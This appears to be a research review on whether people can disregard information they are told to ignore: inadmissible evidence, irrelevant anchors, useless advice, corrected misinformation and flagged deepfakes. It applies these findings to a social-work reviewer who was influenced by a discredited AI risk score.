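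The judges also had difficulty ignoring a conversation between a lawyer and client, the sexual history of an alleged rape victim, a plaintiff's criminal record, and information that prosecutors had promised not to use at sentencing. This happened even when the judges themselves had ruled the information inadmissible. Reactance is an unlikely explanation in those cases, since nobody else had restricted the judges' freedom to use the information.

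In two cases, however, the judges managed to ignore inadmissible information. One involved a confession that police had obtained after the suspect asked for a lawyer. In the other, the judges decided whether police had good enough grounds for a search, and some of them knew what the search had found. The second result is surprising because hindsight bias should make the grounds look better to judges who know that the police found something. Wistrich and colleagues point out that both cases directly involved constitutional rights, which may have made the judges more determined to follow the rule. Dividing the judges between versions of each case also made a modest effect harder to detect, so these two results do not show that the information had no influence.

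Inadmissible information may also have less influence when a decision is more structured. Judges ruling on a search can use precedent to decide what to look for, but they have no comparable method for valuing the loss of an arm. Wistrich and colleagues recommend guidelines or schedules for damages such as pain and suffering, partly because these would leave less room for inadmissible information to affect the award. By the same reasoning, the score of 85 should have less influence on a reviewer who works through a fixed list of questions about the family than on one who gives a single overall impression.

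The judges' experiments compare D2 with D0 and have no D1, so they measure residual influence but cannot show whether the reminders reduced the information's influence. A plaintiff who would accept $175,000 may know of weaknesses in his claim, so a judge who cared only about getting the amount right would have had some reason to use the number. The law excludes settlement offers mainly so that people can negotiate freely.

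### Adding four aids to the instruction

Sandberg and colleagues looked for additions that would make the plain instruction work better. Their participants read about a man on trial for second-degree murder after he shot someone in a bar fight and claimed self-defence. The inadmissible evidence was a previous conviction. The researchers tested four aids:

- Before the trial, participants committed themselves to disregarding any inadmissible evidence.
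- They gave advice to help future jurors do the same.
- The judge explained that the conviction was too old to be of much relevance.
- The defence lawyer asked in his closing speech why the prosecution had mentioned such an old conviction, and suggested that it had done so because its case was weak.

Study 1 assigned 322 people to the sixteen possible combinations of these aids, and every participant received the judge's instruction to disregard. No single aid, pair or set of three had a significant effect. Only the term for all four together was significant, with a p-value of 0.03. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect.) Sandberg and colleagues report that not-guilty votes rose from 48% without any aids to 60% with all four.

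This is weak evidence for the package because the analysis tested fifteen effects without correcting for multiple comparisons. If none of the effects were real and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%.

The 48% is also doubtful. The paper used effect coding, which normally enters each aid as +1 when present and −1 when absent. The constant in the regression then reflects the average of all sixteen groups, and 48% appears to be that average. If so, the published coefficients imply not-guilty rates of about 54% with no aids, 60% with all four, and 65% with every aid except the judge's explanation. Each group had about twenty people, so these gaps amount to roughly one vote. The significant term would then favour groups with zero, two or four aids over groups with one or three, which is little evidence that the aids work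 only in combination.

Study 2 was a larger and simpler test, with 624 new participants and all three groups that the three-group test requires.

| Group | Participants | Found him guilty |
|---|---|---|
| Never heard about the conviction (D0) | 161 | 43.5% |
| Heard about it, with no objection (D1) | 152 | 44.7% |
| Heard about it and received the plain instruction (D2) | 155 | 46.5% |
| Heard about it and received the instruction with all four aids | 156 | 37.2% |

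The overall test found no significant difference among the four groups (p = 0.371). In a planned comparison, people who received the package convicted less often than people who received only the plain instruction (37.2% versus 46.5%, one-tailed p = 0.049). A one-tailed test counts only differences in the predicted direction. Sandberg and colleagues had registered that prediction in advance, which makes the choice defensible, but the two-tailed p-value was 0.098. They also write that people who received the plain instruction were 1.47 times more likely to convict, but 1.47 is the ratio of the odds. The ratio of the conviction rates is 1.25.

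People who heard about the previous conviction without an objection convicted only 1.2 percentage points more often than people who never heard about it. Because there was so little influence to remove, the share removed comes out at −150% for the plain instruction and 625% for the package, and neither figure is meaningful. Sandberg and colleagues describe the study as further evidence that such instructions fail, although they concede that the evidence's lack of effect could explain the result. The residual for the plain instruction is 3 percentage points, plus or minus about 11, so the instruction may have worked completely or failed by a sizeable amount.

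Engel, Golder and Rahal (2024), in *Who is Afraid of the Pink Elephant*, had the same trouble with previous convictions. They wanted to compare ways of removing the bias that a criminal record creates, but repeatedly failed to find any significant bias, even when they changed who mentioned the record and how closely the earlier crime resembled the new one. They found a strong effect as soon as they switched to an unauthorised wiretap. Their experiments had 1,432 participants in total, so a previous conviction was probably a poor choice of evidence for testing an instruction.

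### Disregard or leniency

The package group in Study 2 convicted 6.3 points less often than the people who had never heard about the conviction. This gap could be due to chance, since its margin of error is also about 11 points. If it is real, the package did more than make people disregard the evidence.

The aids could have reduced guilty verdicts without making participants disregard the old conviction. In the closing speech, participants heard that the prosecution's case was weak, which is a reason to acquit regardless of the old conviction. Committing to fairness and advising future jurors may have made them more cautious about convicting anyone. The old conviction had raised the rate of guilty verdicts by only about a percentage point, so removing its influence could have lowered the rate by only about that much. Most of any real effect of the package must therefore have come from something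 else, such as general leniency.

A fifth group would help to settle this. It would receive as much of the package as possible but never learn about the conviction. The commitment and the request for advice could stay the same, and the defence lawyer could call the case weak without mentioning the conviction. If this group also convicted less often than D0, the package itself would be making jurors more lenient. Experiments on AI outputs have the same problem when an aid favours one answer. Telling the reviewer that false alarms harm families would lower her rating from 52 towards 40 even if she had never seen the score.

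Engel and colleagues tested aids aimed more clearly at helping people disregard evidence. One instruction acknowledged that ignoring the evidence is difficult and asked participants to make the effort. Another explained why doing so matters for a fair trial. A third aid was a cash bonus for giving the same verdict as the majority of people who had not seen the evidence. This is the prize suggested earlier for testing whether people are unwilling or unable to disregard information.

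The aids reduced the wiretap's effect but did not eliminate it. If the bonus also only reduced it, unwillingness to disregard the recording is probably not the whole explanation. But the bonus creates another difficulty, because participants have to guess how others would vote without hearing the recording. Someone who has heard it and finds the man obviously guilty may sincerely expect those others to convict him too.

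### Sklansky's defence of instructions

Lawyers have long been cynical about instructions to disregard. In 1949 Justice Robert Jackson of the US Supreme Court called the belief that they cure prejudice "unmitigated fiction". Sklansky thinks this cynicism is mistaken and that the instructions probably work, although imperfectly and better in some circumstances than others.

He first distinguishes forgetting evidence from disregarding it. Nobody can erase a memory on request, but a juror who remembers a recording may still be able to reach a verdict without relying on it. He also distinguishes whether an instruction works perfectly from whether it works at all. Trials contain many sources of error, and he asks whether the influence that remains after an instruction adds much to that error.

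Sklansky lists 33 published experiments with mock jurors. Instructions succeeded in some, failed in others and occasionally backfired, and later studies seldom reproduced the specific findings of earlier ones. Researchers have also misreported results that favour instructions. A 1973 study at the London School of Economics found that an instruction eliminated the effect of a previous conviction in both a rape case and a theft case. Different later papers said the study had found that the instruction worked only in the rape case, only slightly, or not at all.

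He finds four common flaws in the experiments:

- Some have no D1 group. They compare people who received the instruction with people who never heard the evidence, which he likens to testing a drug by comparing treated patients with people who were never ill.
- Most ask individuals for a verdict without letting them deliberate, and deliberation appears to help.
- Some use instructions that make little sense. In one, the judge excluded a police officer's testimony because his stakeout "did not legally extend" to what he had seen the defendant do.
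- Some treat the absence of a significant effect as proof that the instruction had no effect, even when the sample was too small to tell.

Sklansky adds that journals and researchers have probably favoured results that embarrass the law, but he offers less evidence for this.

His criticism of the missing D1 groups is correct, and it also applies to the experiments with judges. But experimenters still need the D0 group, because even if an instruction reduces the evidence's influence, some may remain. The statistical error he describes can also make instructions look more effective than they are. If a small study finds no significant difference between people who received the instruction and people who never heard the evidence, that does not show that the instruction removed all the influence.

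He agrees with Steblay and colleagues on the main point, accepting their average result that some influence remains after an instruction, but they differ over how much this matters. A court that excludes evidence to discourage illegal searches may be satisfied if the evidence loses most of its influence, because the police then gain little by breaking the rules. A partial reduction is less reassuring for a family whose rating is still 12 points too high because of another family's file, even if the error could have been 20 points.

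### From inadmissible evidence to flagged AI outputs

Which experiment best matches a flagged AI output depends on why someone wants the output ignored. An output that is simply wrong resembles the inaudible tape or the story about the wrong teaching assistant. People in those experiments disregarded more than when they were told only that a rule or discretion required it. The average result across all jury studies therefore probably understates how well people would disregard such outputs, because many of the studies used evidence that people had good reason to believe. The illegal wiretap is a better guide when an office bans an accurate score for reasons of policy or fairness, and in that case much of the score's influence may remain.

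Even for an output known to be wrong, the two closest experiments had different results. The instruction removed all of the measured influence in one and about half in the other. Part of the difference may come from how the experimenters measured influence. Kassin and Sommers counted guilty verdicts, which miss a change in a juror whose suspicion rises from 20% to 40% because that juror still votes to acquit. Golding and Hauselt used a rating scale, which can register smaller shifts. The reviewer enters a number from 0 to 100, so influence too small to change a verdict could still change her rating.

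An AI risk score also differs from the wiretap recording, which gave jurors a fact they could not have learned elsewhere. The score is usually a judgment about information that the reviewer can read for herself, so she can still make a sound decision without it. Wistrich and colleagues conclude from earlier research that people disregard information more successfully when they do not need it. But the score is also a ready-made answer on the same scale as her own rating, much like the $175,000 settlement demand that judges failed to ignore.

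The strength of the other evidence should also matter. Wistrich and colleagues cite a 1973 experiment by Stanley Sue and colleagues in which an inadmissible recording biased verdicts despite an instruction to disregard it when the rest of the case was weak, but had no effect, regardless of the judge's instructions, when the rest was strong. A discredited score may likewise bias reviewers most when the file is thin or ambiguous, which is also when they are most likely to want help from the software.

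Deliberation seems to help jurors follow instructions to disregard evidence. In a 1994 experiment by Jeffrey Kerwin and David Shaffer, an instruction appeared wholly effective for jurors who deliberated but only partly effective for those who decided alone. Sklansky notes that other researchers have seen mock jurors remind one another to disregard inadmissible evidence. An office reviewer usually lacks this help because she works alone and enters her rating before anyone hears her reasons.

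Kerwin and Shaffer also found that the instruction changed deliberating jurors' verdicts but not their personal beliefs. That may be enough for a jury, because its work ends with the verdict. But the reviewer might enter 40 while still privately believing that the children are in danger, and that belief could affect how she acts if she visits the family the next morning.

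## Experiments with irrelevant numbers, useless advice and corrected information

Mock jurors and judges often had good reason to believe the evidence they were supposed to ignore, so some may have used it on purpose. In other experiments, participants had no such reason because they knew that a number was random, that advice was worthless or that part of a story was false. None of these experiments involved a working AI system whose output someone had flagged. The closest ones used numbers that participants believed a computer had generated at random.

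### Advice that people know is useless

People in advice experiments usually give good advice too little weight. *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems* (Treffenstädt, 2017) reports that they do so even when the advice is a statistical forecast that beats their own judgment and they can see the outcomes. People this reluctant to take good advice should find it easy to ignore bad advice.

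People do not completely ignore advice they have been told is useless. In *On the inability to ignore useless advice*, Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2017) ran four experiments in which they introduced the advice as useless, and participants still moved their estimates towards it. Schultze had found the same thing in his dissertation, *Die Übernutzung nicht valider Ratschläge* (2010), where participants learned that their "advice" consisted of random numbers from a computer. They relied heavily on supposedly competent advisers, but still gave the random numbers some weight.

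A random number should get zero weight, so any positive average weight is overuse. If the reviewer first estimated 40 and gave a worthless score of 85 a weight of 0.1, she would finish at 44.5.

Some of this overuse could be deliberate. Treffenstädt lists several social reasons for taking poor advice. People may adjust their estimates slightly so that the adviser keeps offering help, or because a social norm obliges them to show an expert some regard. These reasons hardly apply to a random number from a computer, but participants may also doubt the experimenter and suspect that the numbers contain some truth. Schultze attributed the overuse partly to participants misjudging the numbers' validity in this way and partly to the one-sided recall that the selective-accessibility model describes.

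The 2017 experiments therefore controlled statistically for intentional use, and the shift towards the useless advice remained. The logic is easiest to see if the weight has two parts:

Weight of advice = deliberate part + anchoring part

The control estimates how far people's judgments would shift without deliberately using the numbers. Its accuracy depends on how well the experimenters measured intention. A participant who half believes the numbers but denies using them will seem to have been influenced by anchoring.

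Schultze and colleagues also found that the anchoring part did not depend on the quality of the advice, so it can help or harm. Suppose anchoring always adds 0.1 to the weight a person gives advice. If she deliberately gives an equally accurate adviser a weight of 0.3, she ends up at 0.4, which is closer to the best weight of 0.5. If the advice is useless and she deliberately gives it no weight, she ends up at 0.1 when the best weight is zero. Most users of an AI system would never notice anchoring, because it harms their decisions only when the output is bad.

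When advice is useless, clipping weights to the range from 0 to 1 can create a false effect. If half the participants happen to move towards the advice by a weight of 0.2 and half move away by the same amount, the true average is zero. Clipping changes the negative weights to zero, which raises the average to 0.1.

Labels make some difference. Hütter and Fiedler (2019), in *Advice taking under uncertainty*, presented the same information either as advice or as an arbitrary anchor. Participants were partly sensitive to its source and validity, but the arbitrary anchors still had some influence.

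Advice experiments probably understate the problem for the reviewer, because their participants make an estimate before they see the advice. That gives them a view of their own to stick to, but the reviewer saw the 85 before she had formed any view of the family.

### Warning people about an irrelevant number

In Wilson and colleagues' fifth experiment, 408 psychology students who knew little about the answer estimated how many physicians the local phone book listed. Most of them first copied down an identification number of about 1,930 and said whether it was higher or lower than the number of physicians. The experimenters gave some students a warning close to an instruction to disregard, telling them that a number in a person's head can influence later answers and asking them to "please be careful not to have this contamination effect happen to you".

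One group gave an estimate before receiving any warning, so its first answer can serve as D1. The last two columns are calculated from the published averages.

| What the students had seen and heard | Average estimate | Share of influence removed | Residual influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No number | 219 | | |
| The number, with no warning yet | 745 | | 526 |
| Early warning that large numbers raise estimates | 487 | 49% | 268 |
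| The same, naming the identification number as a possible cause | 539 | 39% | 320 |
| The more specific warning, given after they copied the number | 501 | 46% | 282 |
| False warning that large numbers lower estimates | 641 | 20% | 422 |

Wilson and colleagues' averages suggest that accurate warnings removed roughly two-fifths to half of the number's influence, although a few very high guesses can shift averages like these. Students warned after their first estimate also lowered it significantly, but not by enough. Wilson and colleagues call the warnings unsuccessful because every warned group still gave higher estimates than the students who saw no number. They also found no significant difference between any two of the groups that saw it. Neither result means that the warnings achieved nothing, and Sklansky criticises the same inference in jury research.

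The warnings persuaded students that such numbers influence people in general, but not that they themselves were vulnerable. Students who reported no influence gave an average estimate of 365, well above 219. A reviewer's claim that she has disregarded a score is therefore poor evidence that she has.

A prize for accuracy did not clearly help either. In another experiment, with 58 students, some could win a dinner for two if their estimate of the number of physicians was the most accurate. The irrelevant number shifted their estimates about as much as it shifted those of students whose prize depended on a different question, though the sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit from the incentive. Students competing on the physicians question believed that they had resisted the irrelevant number better than other people.

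Irrelevant numbers do not always influence people, however. In the first of the five experiments, a random number influenced students' guesses about how many member countries the United Nations had, but only among students who knew little about the organization. In the third, copying out five pages of numbers affected a later estimate, but copying out one page of seven numbers had no detectable effect. The numbers also had no significant effect on answers to the filler questions that followed. A score that a reviewer glances at among many other figures may therefore have little effect. But an AI system usually displays its score prominently and on the scale the reviewer has to use, which encourages the comparison that produced the largest effects.

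### Lawyers who rolled their own anchor

Students making guesses about a phone book have little at stake and no professional training. Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack tested legal professionals in *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006). The participants read the relevant passages of the penal code and the case of a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time, then chose her sentence.

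*Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) describes two of the experiments. In one, practising judges and prosecutors with an average of thirteen years' experience read that the prosecutor demanded either three or nine months on probation. The instructions stated that the demand was a random number and represented no legal expertise. Participants still gave longer sentences after the higher demand. In the other, junior lawyers produced the demand by throwing dice that the researchers had loaded to give either three or nine. They wrote the result on their questionnaires, said whether it was too low, too high or just right, and passed sentence.

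The junior lawyers who rolled nine gave an average of about 7.8 months, and those who rolled three gave about 5.3. The gap of 2.5 months is 42% of the six-month difference between the two demands. If everyone had disregarded the dice, any gap would have been due to chance.

Only 79% of the junior lawyers called the demand irrelevant to their decision. The other 21% might have used it deliberately, but they probably could not have produced the whole 2.5-month gap. If they had adopted the dice result as their sentence and everyone else had ignored it, the averages would have differed by about 1.3 months. The group had only about forty people, so the true gap could be considerably smaller or larger.

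This design has no group that passed sentence without a demand, so it cannot show whether the high number raised sentences, the low number reduced them, or both. Another experiment with judges, described in *The Impact of Cognitive Biases on Professionals’ Decision-Making*, does include an unexposed group. In a personal injury case, half the judges first ruled on a motion to dismiss the claim for falling short of the court's $75,000 minimum. They then awarded an average of $882,000, compared with $1,249,000 among judges who only had to set the damages. Considering the irrelevant threshold was therefore associated with awards about 29% lower, although nobody had told the judges to disregard it.

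In Englich's research, trial judges followed a sentence proposed by a first-year computer science student, and they shifted their sentences after a spectator shouted "Give him five years in jail!" or "Set him free!" Experienced judges were as biased as junior lawyers and more certain of their decisions. If AI outputs influence people the same way, an office cannot assume that its senior reviewers will be better at ignoring a discredited score, or that their confidence means they have ignored it.

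### How well anchoring replicates

Anchoring is one of the better-replicated effects in psychology, but the strongest replication did not use random numbers. The Many Labs project, published in 2014, asked more than 6,000 people four classic anchoring questions. For one question, some participants read that San Francisco is more than 1,500 miles from New York and others read that it is less than 6,000 miles away, and the two groups then gave very different estimates of the distance. Both statements are true and narrow the range of possible answers, so the result does not confirm that people are influenced by numbers they know to be worthless.

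The size of the replicated effect depends on how it is measured. *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias?*, a LessWrong post about this kind of replication, points out that the raw shifts were smaller than in the original study even though the reported effect size was larger. This can happen because a standardised effect size is the shift divided by the spread of people's answers. For example, a shift of 20 points with a spread of 40 gives an effect size of 0.5, while a shift of 15 with a spread of 10 gives 1.5. An office that wants to know how far a discredited score will move its ratings needs the shift in points.

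Palo Alto University's *Anchoring effects might have undesirable consequences* summarises a meta-analysis that found anchoring in legal decisions. The effect seemed to depend on the situation, and preliminary evidence suggested that legal expertise and the relevance of the anchor matter. This appears to conflict with Englich's finding that experience made no difference. Small experiments with professionals cannot settle the disagreement, and the result from the dice should not serve as a general estimate for experts.

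### Looking for reasons against the number

Warning people that a number may influence them leaves them to work out what to do about it, whereas "consider the opposite" has them think of reasons why the number is wrong. *Magic of Figures* concludes from earlier studies that financial incentives and information about anchoring usually fail to protect people, while arguments against the anchor can reduce its effect. In one of these studies, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) asked car experts to value a used car after hearing a suggested price. The suggestion influenced the experts less when they had to name arguments against it.

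One-sided recall would explain this result, because the search brings neglected facts back to mind. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence that people adjust in a single direction away from an anchor. This is another reason to have a reviewer reconsider the facts, since telling her to keep moving away from the 85 may be a poor way to help her.

The exercise favours one answer, as did some of the aids in the jury experiments, so a fair test needs a group that looks for reassuring facts in the same file without having seen a score. Unlike disregarding the number, considering the opposite makes her think about it for longer. That may be useful when an output is doubtful but possibly right. When the score came from another family's file, she has no reason to look for evidence against it, and she might do better to list facts on both sides.

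### Corrected stories

Unlike bare numbers, many AI outputs are summaries or include reasons. The closest experiments to this give people a story and then correct part of it. Johnson and Seifert (1994), in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, gave participants a series of messages about a warehouse fire. Early messages suggested that a short circuit had started the fire near a closet holding carelessly stored flammable materials, including paint and gas cylinders. A later correction stated that the closet had been empty. Participants then answered questions about the fire, such as what might have made the smoke toxic, and the researchers counted the answers that relied on the stored materials.

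The researchers gave some participants the correction immediately after the false message and others only later in the story. The second group had more time to build on the false detail, so they should have had more conclusions to undo. Yet both groups made equally many inferences based on the stored materials. Johnson and Seifert took this as evidence that people not only fail to revise old conclusions but also draw new ones from information they have already heard corrected.

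An earlier phone call might therefore not have helped the reviewer much. Even if her colleague had rung ten seconds after the score and its reasons appeared, instead of ten minutes, the reviewer could still have used the false police call-outs when she later tried to explain why the child was tired.

In further experiments, the stored materials influenced participants' answers when the materials helped explain the fire, but not when participants had come across them incidentally. Giving participants evidence of another cause, such as arson, reduced references to the materials more than a retraction alone did. This fits the mental-model account of continued influence.

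Part of the improvement may come from the way researchers count answers. After a bare retraction, a participant who can think of only one cause for the toxic smoke will name the flammable materials in the closet. If she also hears about arson, she may name that instead because it is more recent or more striking, even if she still half believes the materials were there. Counting how often people mention the old cause cannot distinguish her from someone who no longer believes it. Asking participants to rate how likely it is that the closet held flammable materials would do this better.

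People may also wonder why anyone mentioned the false detail. *The Implications of Corrections: Then Why Did You Mention It?* (Bush, Johnson and Seifert, 1994) addresses this problem. A bare denial, such as a notice that reads only "score withdrawn", can leave a reader suspecting that the original information was partly true.

### Two meta-analyses of corrections

In 2020, Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants. On average, corrections did not fully remove the effect of misinformation, but the remaining effect was tiny, a correlation of about 0.05, or roughly a tenth of a standard deviation. Corrections worked less well when the false information had come from a credible source, when people had seen it several times, or when the correction was delayed. All three conditions can apply to an AI score that an office trusts and that appears on every page of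 a file.

An earlier meta-analysis by Man-pui Sally Chan and colleagues (2017), with 52 samples and 6,878 participants, found that much more influence remained after correction, between 0.75 and 1.06 standard deviations. Misinformation had an effect of 2.41 to 3.08 standard deviations, and debunking reduced belief by 1.14 to 1.33. Corrections removed a little under half of the influence if the debunking effect is compared with the original effect, or about two-thirds if the remaining effect is used instead. These estimates differ because the figures rest on partly different comparisons, but a substantial amount of influence remains under both.

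The two meta-analyses' estimates of the influence that remains after a correction differ by a factor of seven or more, so neither provides a standard figure for corrected AI outputs. They pooled different experiments, and overcorrection in some may have offset continued influence in others. Chan and colleagues found that misinformation persisted more strongly when people had come up with their own reasons to support it, as a reviewer has after spending ten minutes looking through a file for signs of danger.

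Corrections rarely seem to strengthen belief in the false claims they address. In experiments published in 2019, Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people and found none that did. The backfire that some jury studies reported after a judge's order is therefore a poor basis for predicting how people respond to a plain factual correction.

### How much influence remains

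Some influence usually remains in all three kinds of experiment, but they measure it on different scales. Among the students Wilson accurately warned, the number kept roughly 50% to 60% of its original effect. The junior lawyers' sentences differed by 42% of the distance between two dice results, but no comparison group believed the demand was genuine, so it is unknown how much of its influence the lawyers had already removed. People who committed to their own estimate before receiving useless advice still gave the advice some positive weight. Estimates of the influence that remains after a story is corrected range from almost nothing to about one standard deviation.

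The effects are largest and clearest when people had little other information and had to compare their answer with the number. A reviewer with a thick file is better off than a student guessing at a figure that could be checked in a phone book, because she has evidence about the family. But she can't look up the correct rating anywhere, and in that respect she resembles the lawyers choosing a sentence. If the screen also showed reasons for the score, a correction would have to address both the score and the reasons.

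## Experiments in which a particular AI output is declared false

No published experiment appears to have tested the reviewer's situation directly by showing people an AI recommendation, withdrawing it or declaring it wrong, and comparing their decisions with those of people who never saw it. The closest experiments use AI-written articles, fake videos and chatbot conversations. Participants learn that a particular AI output is false, but they mostly report beliefs or assign blame, and few of the experiments include all three groups of the three-group test.

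In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), participants receive advice from an AI agent, learn that it had a hidden incentive, and then rate the advice again and say whether they still plan to act on it. This is the right order of events for the question, but every participant receives both the advice and the disclosure, so the design cannot show what people would have planned without the advice.

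### A ChatGPT article corrected after reading

*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest test with all three groups. The second of its two experiments had 620 American participants. Most read an article containing seven misleading arguments for trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for companies and high earners benefit everyone. ChatGPT had produced the arguments, with invented experts and statistics. A control group read only three neutral statements about economics.

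Some readers of the article then received a correction stating that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading and the evidence largely incorrect. It also summarised criticisms of the theory. Others received a general warning before the article that AI tools can be biased and invent evidence. A third group received both. After a one-minute word puzzle, everyone rated their agreement with seven statements about trickle-down economics.

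Without a warning or correction, the article raised agreement by about 0.85 standard deviations. The figures below are calculated from the published test statistics, assuming groups of equal size.

| What readers received | Share of influence removed | Residual influence (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| General warning before the article | 30% | 0.60 |
| Correction after the article | 43% | 0.48 |
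| Both | 76% | 0.20 |

The correction alone left more than half of the article's influence in place, although the margin of error on the 43% reduction is nearly 30 percentage points. The general warning alone had no statistically significant effect. Spearing and colleagues conclude that the two together eliminated the influence, because readers who received both did not differ significantly from the control group. Sklansky criticised the same inference in jury research. The remaining influence was estimated at 0.20, but could be zero or close to half a standard deviation, and the researchers' own Bayesian test favoured "no difference" by only about two to one.

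The correction also criticized trickle-down economics itself. That would probably have lowered agreement even among people who had never read the article, so part of the 43% may be ordinary persuasion. But the correction rejected only "some" of the article's arguments, so readers who still believed the others were not necessarily ignoring the correction.

Another group read the same article attributed to a human author, and it influenced them about as much as it influenced readers who thought ChatGPT had written it. This result somewhat supports applying the older research on corrected stories to AI-written text.

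### Fake confessions

Experiments with fake videos provide more evidence, though the warning usually comes before the video. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants after exclusions. The researchers preregistered all three, filing their hypotheses and methods before collecting data.

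The first two experiments used a one-minute video in which John Carter, a fictional local official, seems to admit on hidden camera that he took a bribe. In the real version, an actor plays Carter. In the deepfake, software has replaced that actor's face with another's. In the control version, noise from a slot machine drowns out the incriminating words.

Before watching the video, some participants read a warning that it "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video", followed by an explanation that deepfakes appear to show people doing or saying things they never did or said. The warning flagged one output, but the researchers did not tell anyone to disregard it. Afterwards, participants rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime, from −3 ("definitely not") to +3 ("definitely yes"), with 0 labelled "impossible to say".

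In the first experiment, the 75 people who watched the flagged deepfake gave an average rating of 0.87, compared with −0.40 among the 100 who watched the control video. The deepfake group also considered Carter less suitable for public office. Nobody watched the deepfake without a warning, so the experiment shows how much influence remained despite the warning, but not what share the warning removed.

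The second experiment had all three groups and also tested a general warning, "Please be aware of the existence of deepfake videos". The last column is calculated from the averages.

| Video and warning | Average guilt rating | Judged him guilty because of the video | Share of influence removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control video | −0.29 | 10% | |
| Deepfake, no warning | 2.14 | 86% | |
| Deepfake, general warning | 0.73 | 63% | 58% |
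| Deepfake, flagged as fake | 0.62 | 47% | 63% |
| Real video, no warning | 2.18 | 90% | |
| Real video, general warning | 1.49 | 82% | 28% |
| Real video, wrongly flagged as fake | 1.29 | 66% | 36% |

The flag removed about 63% of the deepfake's influence on the ratings, leaving 0.91 points on the seven-point scale. It removed only about half of the influence when measured by how many people called Carter guilty because of the video. Only 34 people watched the flagged deepfake, so the true share could easily be 25 percentage points higher or lower.

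The general warning reduced guilt ratings almost as much as the flag, but it did not make people more likely to think the video was fake. Some of the flag's effect may therefore have come from caution about video evidence in general. Similarly, a reviewer who lowers her rating after the phone call may have become warier of the software without disregarding this particular score.

The warning seemed to work less well on the real video, although the difference could be due to chance. People who watched the deepfake could look for signs that confirmed the warning. Of the 28 who were warned and agreed that the video was fake, 20 mentioned something in the video, such as a visual defect, and only 12 mentioned the warning. A risk score calculated from another family's file looks just like a correct one, so the reviewer has only her colleague's word that it is wrong. The 36% for the real video may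 therefore be a better guide to her case than the 63%.

The third experiment used a different story and newer technology, a generative AI video in which Amelia Palmer, a fictional vegan influencer, admits that someone saw her eating a burger. When asked whether this had happened, people who watched the deepfake with a warning gave an average of 1.04, and people who watched a real version without one gave 2.00. Among people who watched the deepfake, 56% of those who received the warning and 88% of those who did not relied on the video to conclude that she had eaten the burger. The experiment had no control video, so neither the residual nor the share removed can be calculated.

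### Viewers who believed the warning

People who doubt a warning that a video is a deepfake have a reason to keep using the video. Clark and Lewandowsky therefore separately analyzed participants who were warned and afterwards indicated that the video was a deepfake.

In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people in the flagged group thought the video was fake. Their average guilt rating was 0.87, no lower than the whole group's, and 28 of them relied on the video's content to call Carter guilty. In the second experiment, the researchers combined the people who had received either warning. The 47 who thought the video was fake gave an average rating of 0.43, above the control group's −0.29, and 21 of them relied on its content. In the third, the 30 people who believed the flag gave an average rating of 0.67, and half of them relied on Palmer's apparent admission.

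These results are the paper's strongest evidence that people use outputs they know to be fake, but "know" is probably too strong. The participants counted as believing the video was a deepfake appear to include those who answered only "maybe yes" when asked. Someone who thinks a confession is 60% likely to be fake also thinks it is 40% likely to be real, so she can sensibly answer that the man is "maybe" guilty. Separate results for people who answered "definitely yes" would be a much better test.

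The attention check may also have inflated the measured influence. In the first two experiments, participants who watched an audible confession had to remember where Carter said he had hidden the money, and the researchers excluded anyone who got it wrong. Someone who disregarded the fake by no longer listening after seeing the flag would probably have been excluded.

Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge a further problem. John Carter is fictional, and participants knew almost nothing about him apart from the video. Some may have accepted the confession as true within the story they had been asked to judge. Their written explanations gave no sign of this, but the researchers cannot rule it out.

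### A fake witness

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) is a larger follow-up that gave participants information besides the video. It reports two experiments, each with 1,250 people in the United Kingdom. Everyone read a 399-word briefing about a hit-and-run accident. Most then watched a deepfake of a woman who claimed she had seen a local politician driving the car. Some of them first read a warning that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and that its content was "likely to be false". A control group read only the briefing.

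In both experiments, people who received the warning still thought the politician guiltier than the control group did. The published test statistics imply that the warning removed about 40% of the video's influence in the first experiment. In the second, a voiceover introduced the witness as either a respected doctor or a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. The warning removed roughly a third of the video's influence with the first introduction and roughly a fifth with the second. The video with both the warning and the damaging introduction still had about half the influence of the video with the respected-doctor introduction and no warning.

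These groups were about seven times the size of the group that produced the 63% figure, so the lower figures deserve more weight. But the word "likely" left room for doubt, so some participants may have had good reason to give the accusation a little weight. Spearing and colleagues also suggest that rejecting the accusation may have left a gap in people's account of the accident, because they had no alternative explanation. The reviewer would have the same problem after rejecting the false police call-outs.

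People who received the warning also rated the voiceover as less reliable, although the warning was about the video that followed it. A flag can therefore reduce trust in information near the flagged output. If the reviewer began to doubt the accurate school records on the same screen, her rating could be wrong even if the score no longer influenced her.

### Fact-checks and reputations

Deepfakes of real politicians avoid the problem of fictional characters, because viewers already have opinions about the politicians. Hameleers, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) studied more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands in *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors*. Petrova (2026) describes the procedure and results in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*. Americans saw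 either a genuine political address or a deepfake in which Nancy Pelosi seemed to sympathise with the Capitol rioters. In the Dutch deepfake, the moderate Christian Democrat Sybrand Buma seemed to deliver an anti-immigrant speech. Some participants read a point-by-point fact-check immediately after the video.

Viewers found the deepfakes much less believable than the genuine speeches, and the fact-checks lowered belief further. The deepfakes still damaged both politicians' reputations, most among people who had supported them, and the fact-checks did not repair this damage. Most of the damage had faded by the end of the week-long study.

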